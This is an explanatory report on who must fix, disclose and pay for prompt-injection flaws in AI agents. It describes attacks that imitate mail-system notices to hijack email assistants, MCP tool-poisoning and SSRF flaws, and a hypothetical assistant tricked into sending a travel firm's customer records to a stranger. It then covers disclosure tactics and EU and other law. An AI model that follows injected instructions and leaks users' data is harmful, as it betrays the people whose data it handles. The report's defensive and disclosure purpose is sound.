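A finder should therefore explain how the attacker gains control of the trusted part. In Bisheng, anyone could register for an account and use it to add a server configuration, so it made little sense to call that configuration trusted. If the attacker had first needed an administrator's password, the maker would have had a good reason to reject the report.

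#### Model behaviour is out of scope

Every model follows some injected text, so a company that accepted each new wording as a separate vulnerability would never finish fixing them. Anthropic made a version of this argument to Guan when it said that its tool wasn't designed to be hardened against prompt injection. The argument is a fair reason to reject a report whose only result is strange text on the screen of the person who asked for it.

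It is a much worse reason when the product gives the model's output the power to do harm. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested 63 email applications, each with six different models. The attacks imitated technical notices from a mail system and presented the attacker's request as the fix for a fault in the mailbox. They eventually succeeded against all 378 combinations. The choice of model changed only the number of attempts needed, which averaged 2.40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.41 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

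The researchers then added a program that queried the mail provider to check whether the claimed fault was real, and checked that the proposed action suited the user's task. In separate controlled trials, the attack had succeeded 353 times out of 480. With the added program, it never succeeded. Wu and colleagues designed this defence against their own attack, so other attacks may get past it. But because it worked without changing the models, an application maker can't say that only the model vendor could have helped.

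#### Another layer should check

LangChain told OX that application developers must check any input from untrusted sources. A general-purpose library often has no way to distinguish the computer owner's commands from a stranger's, but the application usually does.

Sometimes the other layer is the right place for the repair. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a researcher's account of one server-side request forgery flaw, the type of weakness used against Capital One. It affected the MCP servers of Google, JPMorgan, the software company Weaviate, a French government agency and an Indonesian city. Each of the five fixed its own server.

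Saying that the flaw belongs to another company doesn't solve the problem when that company can't make the check or doesn't know that it should. This happened with the five rejected tool-poisoning reports. A finder can ask the company that rejected the report who is responsible, then read that party's documentation. If the documentation doesn't mention responsibility for the check, probably nobody is making it.

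Some companies told OX Security that their product runs outsiders' commands inside a sandbox. OX accepts that this protects other users' data, but says an attacker could still use the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency or disguise other traffic. A company is entitled to risk a higher electricity bill for itself, but it has a weaker case for accepting the risk that someone will use its machines to attack other people.

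### The 67 email vendors

Wu and colleagues reported their findings to 67 vendors, and the replies show how far an acknowledgement can be from a repair.

| Vendors | Contacted | Acknowledged the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks | 4 | 4 |
| Email applications | 63 | 18 |
| Total | 67 | 22 |

The reports led to 16 CVE identifiers, but the flaws were still unrepaired at publication, so the researchers withheld the identifiers and the vendors' names. Only 29% of the application makers had acknowledged the problem, which affected every application in the study. The other 45 vendors didn't necessarily reject the findings, since Wu and colleagues describe the remaining reports as under review or being fixed.

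The 16 CVE identifiers were withheld, so deployers can't look them up. Withholding them was reasonable while no fixes existed, but it means that assigning a CVE doesn't by itself warn the people at risk.

### What a fix without notice costs deployers

Many organisations find out about flaws by comparing the software they run with published CVE records, which misses any flaw without a record. Lyons quotes Guan as certain that some users had pinned a vulnerable version, meaning that their projects keep using it when a newer one comes out. Those users get a fix only if they change the setting, and without an advisory they don't know that they need to do that or to replace keys an attacker may already have taken.

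Even deployers who install every update may need instructions. On 20 October 2026, the MCP project published five advisories about its software kit for the TypeScript programming language. *MCP-SDK* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that installing the new version was not enough to fix three of the flaws. One of the three could send one client's responses to another client, and operators had to change their own code to stop it. Another let a server accept login tokens issued for a different service, and operators had to change a setting. Without the advisories, an operator could have installed the update and wrongly believed that their server was safe.

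Vendors have a better case for silence when the flaw is on their own servers, where installing a fix once protects every customer. Customers have no version to look up, and a notice that requires no action wastes the time of security teams that already get too many alerts. Publishing the details may also help attackers who want to try the same method on a competitor. The leak Willison described fits this argument, because Anthropic stopped it by changing how one of Claude's tools followed links, and users had nothing to install.

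The argument covers only the copies that the vendor runs. LettaAI fixed its own service, but that didn't protect people who ran the software themselves. In the GitHub case, customers ran Anthropic's and Google's tools in their own automated jobs and could choose which version to use, so they needed to be told. GitHub had a stronger case for staying silent because it runs Copilot Agent on its own systems, but it hadn't fully fixed the problem.

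A repair also can't undo an earlier theft. If the maker of the travel firm's assistant quietly fixes its product in April, the firm may never learn that it lost records in March and has customers to warn. Publishing a CVE for an online service is clearly practical, since Microsoft did so for EchoLeak even though customers didn't have to do anything. For this kind of flaw, a short notice to customers may be even more useful. It should give the dates of the exposure, the kinds of data involved and whether the logs show any misuse.

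### What a finder can do after a refusal

The options below run roughly from least to most risky. A finder doesn't have to exhaust each one before trying the next, especially if someone is already exploiting the flaw.

#### Restate the harm in the company's own terms

GitHub first closed Guan's Copilot report, saying that it couldn't reproduce the problem and that the issue posed no significant security risk. Guan replied with evidence from the product's code that GitHub had built a filter to keep secrets away from the agent's commands, and that his attack bypassed it. This made it hard for GitHub to call the result intended, and it reopened the report.

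The travel-firm researcher can prepare similar replies from the tests she has already run.

| If the assistant's maker answers | She can reply |
|---|---|
| The assistant is supposed to look up bookings | It gave a stranger other people's bookings |
| The employee approved it | The employee saw an ordinary enquiry and was never shown the outgoing records |
| The attacker needs a valid login | The attacker needs only the firm's email address, because the assistant supplies the login |
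| All models follow injected text | A check outside the model reduced the thefts from 16 in 40 runs to none |
| The connector should limit the data | Another connector made no difference, and the assistant can make the check itself |

Users stay exposed while this correspondence goes on, so she should set a limit of perhaps a week. A sceptical company may also tempt her to test more than its policy allows. Anthropic asked Guan to find out whether his attack could also take more sensitive data. She should get any such request in writing before testing further.

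#### Bring in a coordinator

A coordinator such as CERT/CC can bring all the companies into one discussion, where it is harder for any of them to blame a party that isn't present. According to Model Context Protocol, the project's Security Interest Group helps people who have privately reported a flaw in MCP itself to reach the right maintainer. The project's maintainers also check whether a flaw in one official software kit affects the others, so that they can release the fixes together.

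Neither group can force a company to repair its product, so a coordinator may publish the flaw before users have a fix. The finder also gives up some control over the timing and wording of the disclosure.

#### Ask another CNA, or dispute the decision

The CVE Program's rules limit when a second CNA can step in, and a dispute can take a long time. OX's experience suggests also looking for the flaw in other companies' products. Anthropic never accepted that the software kits had a vulnerability, but 12 products built with such code received CVEs. Those CVEs are probably more useful to deployers than one for the kits would be, since a company that runs LiteLLM will search for "LiteLLM" rather than for a weakness in MCP.

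This takes a great deal of work, and the finder may spend months on a dispute and still lose it. OX went through more than 30 disclosures, and its April report listed Jaaz, an AI design tool, under the CVE number that belonged to Bisheng, so anyone who looked up that number for Jaaz would have found the wrong product. Publishing also puts users at risk, because attackers can use a public record of an unrepaired flaw to find where to look.

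#### Seek a change to the documentation

A company that refuses to change its code may still describe the danger. Anthropic updated its security policy nine days after OX first contacted it. OX said the change fixed nothing. Carter Rees, an AI executive, told VentureBeat that the update was a meaningful step but that guidance is no substitute for a control in the software.

Both are right. The advice may help a developer who reads it before building something, but it does nothing for products already in use. A finder should ask for the warning to appear where someone makes the risky choice, such as the page for adding a server, because few people read a policy file first.

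Users may mistake a warning for a fix. The finder risks the company treating the matter as closed and later rejecting similar reports because the behaviour is now documented.

#### Publish with mitigations

OX told Anthropic that it intended to publish, and Anthropic did not object. OX then named most of the affected products, including some without a fix. It told users they could protect themselves by taking the services off the public internet, running them in a sandbox, or switching off those that had no patch. Wu and colleagues also published before the repairs were ready, but named no vendors.

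Naming the affected products and withholding their names are both defensible choices. Only some products let outsiders set the command in the way OX described, so their users needed the names to know they should act. Every email application that Wu and colleagues tested failed, so a buyer can assume any similar product is at risk. Naming the applications would have added little to that warning and would have given attackers a list of targets.

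Publishing the flaw carries the greatest risk to users, because some attackers will read the advice before the people it is meant for. Leaving out the working attack reduces that risk but doesn't remove it. The finder may lose a reward if the company's terms forbid publication, and may be threatened with legal action.

If the assistant's maker still refuses to act, the travel-firm researcher should publish the workaround as planned. She should send the maker her draft a week before publication and offer to include its reply. This gives the maker a reason to correct any factual errors, such as a wrong list of affected versions, before customers rely on them.

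## What the law requires of each party

Responsibility tables and disclosure policies are mostly voluntary, but legal duties apply whether or not a company has agreed to them. The three that matter after an exploit are the duties to repair the flaw, notify others and compensate the people harmed. Different laws create these duties and put them on different parties. In the European Union, which has the most detailed rules, the travel firm could have to warn and pay its customers after a theft that its supplier was better placed to prevent.

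### Reporting exploited flaws in the EU

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report two kinds of event, including those affecting products already on sale.

A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. A severe incident can be an attack that puts malicious code into a product or could do so. If the Act covered Cline's free program at all, the theft of Cline's publishing token would probably have qualified as a severe incident, because the thief could add code to a release.

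| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available | Within one month of the fuller notification |

The manufacturer files each report on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which also passes it to a national incident response team. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* tells manufacturers not to delay the early warning while they analyse the flaw.

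The European Commission published non-binding guidance on the Act in July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), it interprets "becoming aware" in the same way as data protection guidance, which treats an organisation as aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has happened. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* says that a customer complaint or a media report can start the reporting period. An outside researcher's email could too, but only if it contains evidence of a real attack. Khan's first report to Cline would not have counted, because he had no evidence then that anyone had used the flaw.

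The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the flaw and how to protect themselves. The Act sets no deadline in hours for this, but the national team may inform users itself if the manufacturer is too slow. Users are the people and organisations that use the product, so the travel firm would get this notice but its 12,000 customers would not.

The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. That seems broad enough to cover an assistant that a prompt injection can trick into giving a stranger the customer list, even if its maker calls the behaviour expected. Manufacturers are also responsible for the components in their products, so it would be a poor defence to say that the weakness is in the model and that every model has it. Whether prompt injection counts as a vulnerability is still untested.

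Enforcement is weak for now. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover for breaking the reporting rules, but the article on fines doesn't apply until December 2027. Even then, small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

### Agents that run only in a browser

Many agents fall outside the Act because their users never install anything. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that, under the Commission's guidance, an app on a user's phone is a product, while a web application that people use only through a browser generally isn't. A browser extension is a product because it runs on the user's device.

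If an installed product needs its maker's own online service to perform one of its functions, the Act covers that service as well. The Act could therefore cover the email assistant when its maker supplies an add-on for the travel firm's mail program, but not when the firm uses the same assistant in a browser. This boundary is odd for agents, because an attacker can steal the same 12,000 records in both cases.

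A rented model is probably not part of the assistant for this purpose. SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* gives the example of a generic storage service from another company. The manufacturer must assess the service as a component, but it isn't normally part of the manufacturer's own product. A model that thousands of companies rent through the same online interface seems to be a similarly generic service.

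Browser-only services may instead have duties under NIS2, the EU's directive on the security of important organisations, which covers medium-sized and large cloud providers. NIS2 also requires an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72, but only for significant incidents.

Free connectors are often outside the Act too. The Act covers open-source software only if its maker supplies it commercially, for example by charging for it. A foundation that supports open-source software for commercial use may count as a "steward", which has lighter duties and can't be fined. The foundation that now holds MCP could be one.

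### A duty to repair from December 2027

From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must fix vulnerabilities in their products without delay for as long as they support them, normally at least five years. Products placed on the market before that date are exempt from this duty unless their manufacturers substantially modify them afterwards.

Several of the new requirements address problems that finders have had with AI companies:

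- Products must have secure default settings, with an exception for products tailored to one business customer.
- Manufacturers must publish information about the flaws they fix. They may wait until users have had a chance to install the update, but they can't keep a fix secret indefinitely.
- Users must be able to reach a contact point for reporting flaws, and it can't consist only of automated tools.

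The Act also requires a manufacturer to report a flaw in someone else's component to whoever makes or maintains that component. If the manufacturer has written a fix, it must share the code or documentation. According to Addleshaw Goddard, under the guidance the manufacturer need not make this report if it can confirm that the maintainer already knows, or if the component no longer has a maintainer.

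A manufacturer that tells a component's maker about a flaw must also deal with the flaw in its own product. Under these rules, an application maker couldn't reject a report just because the faulty code came from a framework. The framework's maker could still decline to act if its code is free and outside the Act. The application maker would then have to add its own check, as the makers of LiteLLM and Bisheng did for local MCP servers.

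A manufacturer has to report a component's flaw to the authorities, and meet the reporting deadlines, only if attackers have exploited the flaw in the manufacturer's own product. If two assistants include the same faulty connector and attackers exploit it in only one of them, only that assistant's maker has to report it.

### Personal data and the 72-hour notice

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018 and covers both online services and installed software. It distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf.

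The travel firm is the controller of its customers' records. The assistant's maker is a processor because its service handles those records for the firm. If the maker sends records to the model vendor, the vendor is normally a further processor, and the maker is fully liable to the firm if the vendor fails to meet its data protection duties. The connector's maker is a processor only if it runs the connector itself. If the firm downloaded the connector and runs it on its own machines, the connector's maker never handles the data and has no duties under the GDPR.

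Controllers and processors must both keep data secure in proportion to the risk. Before December 2027, this is the closest the law comes to a duty to repair. The firm would have to limit what the assistant's login can access, and the maker would have to fix serious weaknesses in its service.

After a breach, the GDPR requires up to three notices:

- A processor that learns of a breach must tell the controller without undue delay.
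- The controller must tell its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the firm doesn't have all the details by then, it can send them later.
- If the risk to people is high, the controller must also tell them without undue delay, in plain language, what happened and what the consequences may be.

The controller can skip the last notice if, for example, the stolen data was encrypted and the thief can't read it. If writing to everyone would take disproportionate effort, the controller must make a public announcement or inform people in an equally effective way. That would help the travelling companions in the bookings, whose addresses the firm may not have.

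The Commission has proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which would extend the 72-hour limit to 96 hours, according to Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*. The package would also require notice to the authority only for breaches with a higher risk, as the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* explains.

Neither change was law in early December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed a position, which they still had to negotiate with the Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Companies should plan for a 72-hour limit and check whether the law has changed before relying on a longer one.

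### Compensation under the GDPR

Anyone who suffers damage because a company broke the GDPR can claim compensation, including for distress. A controller is liable if its processing broke the rules. A processor is liable only if it breached its own duties or acted against the controller's lawful instructions. If both are responsible for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can recover the other's share.

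The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that a data theft by outsiders doesn't by itself prove that the controller's security was inadequate, but that the controller has to prove it was adequate. The court also ruled that a victim's well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage. Compensation may be small. In November 2024, Germany's highest civil court suggested that about €100 could be appropriate for people who had only lost control of their data in a leak from Facebook.

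Agents raise a new argument about the rule that a processor may handle data only as the controller has instructed. The travel firm never told the assistant's maker to send its records to a stranger, so it could argue that the maker acted against its instructions. The maker could answer that it ran the service as agreed and that the firm chose to give the assistant a broad login. That answer seems stronger if the maker warned the firm about broad logins, and weaker if the product couldn't work with a narrow one.

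### Product liability

Under product liability law, an injured person can claim from a manufacturer without proving that it was careless. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. The new directive expressly covers software, even when customers use it as an online service, so it can cover a browser-only agent that falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act.

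According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, the new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write them into national law. If a country misses the deadline, victims there generally can't rely on the directive itself in a claim against a company. An assistant that went on sale in 2025 remains under the old rules unless its maker has substantially modified it since.

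Only natural persons can claim, so the travel firm can't. But a victim needn't have bought or used the product, so this is one of the few laws here that protect bystanders directly. Claims can cover only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. They can't cover property used only for work or data used for professional purposes.

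The 12,000 customers still have their data, but they were harmed because a stranger now has their home addresses and travel plans too. The directive covers the destruction of data and leaves leaks to the GDPR. It would cover the loss if hidden instructions had made an agent on someone's home computer delete family photographs that the owner couldn't restore.

The owner of the photographs could claim from both the maker of the agent and the maker of a defective component, since the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* describes both as liable. An attacker's part in the damage doesn't reduce what a manufacturer owes the victim. If she had added the component herself, without the agent maker's involvement, only the component's maker would be liable, according to the *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart*. That rule would matter for connectors that users download and attach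 to an agent, but it doesn't cover free software that its author supplies outside any business.

The claimant would have to show that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider the possible effects of other products that people will foreseeably connect to it, which matters for agents because they combine several companies' parts. It is less clear how much resistance to prompt injection people are entitled to expect. Comparative tests like Shaikh and Montaruli's could help the claimant, because a maker that chose one of the least resistant models would have trouble arguing that its product was as safe as people were entitled to expect. If the claimant shows that a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it.

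### Contracts that limit what a vendor pays

A company's right to recover its losses from a supplier depends largely on their contract. Business software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months and exclude indirect losses such as lost sales. Large customers can often negotiate a higher cap for data breaches, but a small travel firm usually accepts the standard terms. Open-source licences typically exclude all liability.

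These terms bind only the companies that agreed to them. They don't reduce what a customer whose data was stolen can claim under the GDPR, and the product liability directive forbids manufacturers to exclude or limit their liability to victims by contract. But a manufacturer can agree not to recover what it pays victims from a small company that supplied a defective software component. Such an agreement protects the small supplier, so the company that supplied the faulty code may pay nothing.

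### Courts and governments outside the EU

No court appears to have ruled yet on who must pay when an attacker exploits an AI agent. *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026) concludes that existing law on agency, product liability and contracts gives only partial guidance. The closest decisions concern systems that made mistakes without being attacked.

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. When Jake Moffatt was booking flights after his grandmother's death, the airline's chatbot told him he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket. Another page on the airline's site said he couldn't. Air Canada refused him a refund and argued, in the tribunal's words, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions.

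The tribunal rejected this argument. It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, so the airline was responsible for what the chatbot told customers, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one page of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would help a customer whom an agent misled. It would be less useful to the man who got a dealership's chatbot to offer him a Chevrolet for a dollar, because he could hardly claim he reasonably relied on the offer. It also has little bearing on the stolen bookings, since the travel firm's customers didn't rely on anything the assistant told them.

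Since January 2026, a California statute bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This can cover a model vendor, an application maker and a deployer. The statute doesn't set how much each should pay, and defendants can still dispute that they caused the harm, argue that they couldn't have foreseen it, or blame another party. A deployer, for example, could blame the attacker or the model vendor.

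The United States has no general federal law that requires software makers to repair flaws. Every state has a law on notifying people of data breaches, and since January 2026 California has generally required notice within 30 days of discovery. These state laws usually cover fewer kinds of personal data than the GDPR does. In California, the theft of a name with a home address and trip dates wouldn't normally require notice, but the theft of a name with a passport number would.

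Singapore's governance framework for AI agents, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit what an agent can access, make named people responsible for it, and set out security duties in their contracts with suppliers. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Singapore's data protection law requires an organisation to tell the regulator about a breach affecting 500 or more people within three days of assessing that it must be reported. The travel firm's 12,000 records would pass that threshold.

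### The travel firm in March 2027

Suppose the theft happened in the EU, and the researcher contacts the firm and the assistant's maker on Monday 1 March 2027, as she planned. The firm matches her booking numbers to its own records by noon. The maker confirms the attack by 5 p.m. The assistant comes with an add-on that the firm installed, so the Cyber Resilience Act applies. In this example, the Digital Omnibus has not yet changed the GDPR.

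| Deadline | Who must give notice | Who must receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March, 5 p.m. | Assistant's maker | National response team and ENISA: early warning |
| Thursday 4 March, noon | Travel firm | Data protection authority |
| Thursday 4 March, 5 p.m. | Assistant's maker | National response team and ENISA: fuller notification |
| Without undue delay | Travel firm | The 12,000 customers and, if necessary by public announcement, their travelling companions |
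| Without undue delay after discovery | Assistant's maker | Any other business customer whose records attackers took |
| Promptly; no fixed number of hours | Assistant's maker | Affected users of the assistant, with advice on protecting themselves |
| Monday 22 March | Assistant's maker | National response team and ENISA: final report, if a workaround is available on 8 March |

If the assistant ran only in a browser, the Act would not require the maker to report to ENISA or notify users, although NIS2 might require something similar. The travel firm's deadlines would stay the same. If the omnibus had already taken effect as proposed, the firm would have until noon on Friday 5 March to tell the authority.

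The customers would most naturally claim against the travel firm. They know its name, it controlled their data, and it would have to justify the broad login. They could also claim against the assistant's maker if it had neglected its own security duties. A claim against the model vendor would be harder, because they would have to show that the vendor broke one of its duties as a processor when its model followed a hidden instruction. They could claim against the maker of a connector that the firm ran itself only under national negligence law, and the connector worked as designed.

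In an example with invented figures, the firm pays 3,000 customers €100 each and spends €60,000 on the investigation and letters, for a total loss of €360,000. If the assistant costs €9,000 a year and the contract has the usual cap of one year's fees, the firm recovers at most €9,000, or 2.5% of its loss.

The firm might recover more from the maker under the GDPR. If a court found the maker 40% responsible, the maker's share of the compensation would be €120,000. The maker would argue that the cap applies to this claim too, and whether it does could depend on the wording of the contract and on national law. The firm could also sue the thief, if anyone finds them.

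The party that pays in this example controls only one of the possible repairs.

| Party | What it could change | Its main legal exposure in March 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Travel firm | The reach of its own login | Notices to the authority and customers, compensation and possible fines |
| Assistant's maker | The check on lookups, for every buyer | Its own notices, and a share of the compensation if it neglected security |
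| Model vendor | The model's resistance to injection | Security of any records it handles, with no set standard for resisting injection |
| Connector's maker | Support for limited logins | Little or none if the firm runs the connector itself |

The firm would still be responsible to its customers if the connector didn't support a login with limited permissions. The assistant's maker may also be responsible to the firm for a model that the maker can't retrain.

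From December 2027, the maker of an installed assistant will be legally required to repair it, which moves responsibility closer to the company that can make the repairs. A firm that uses a browser-only assistant with a free connector will still have to secure repairs through its contracts or choose other products.
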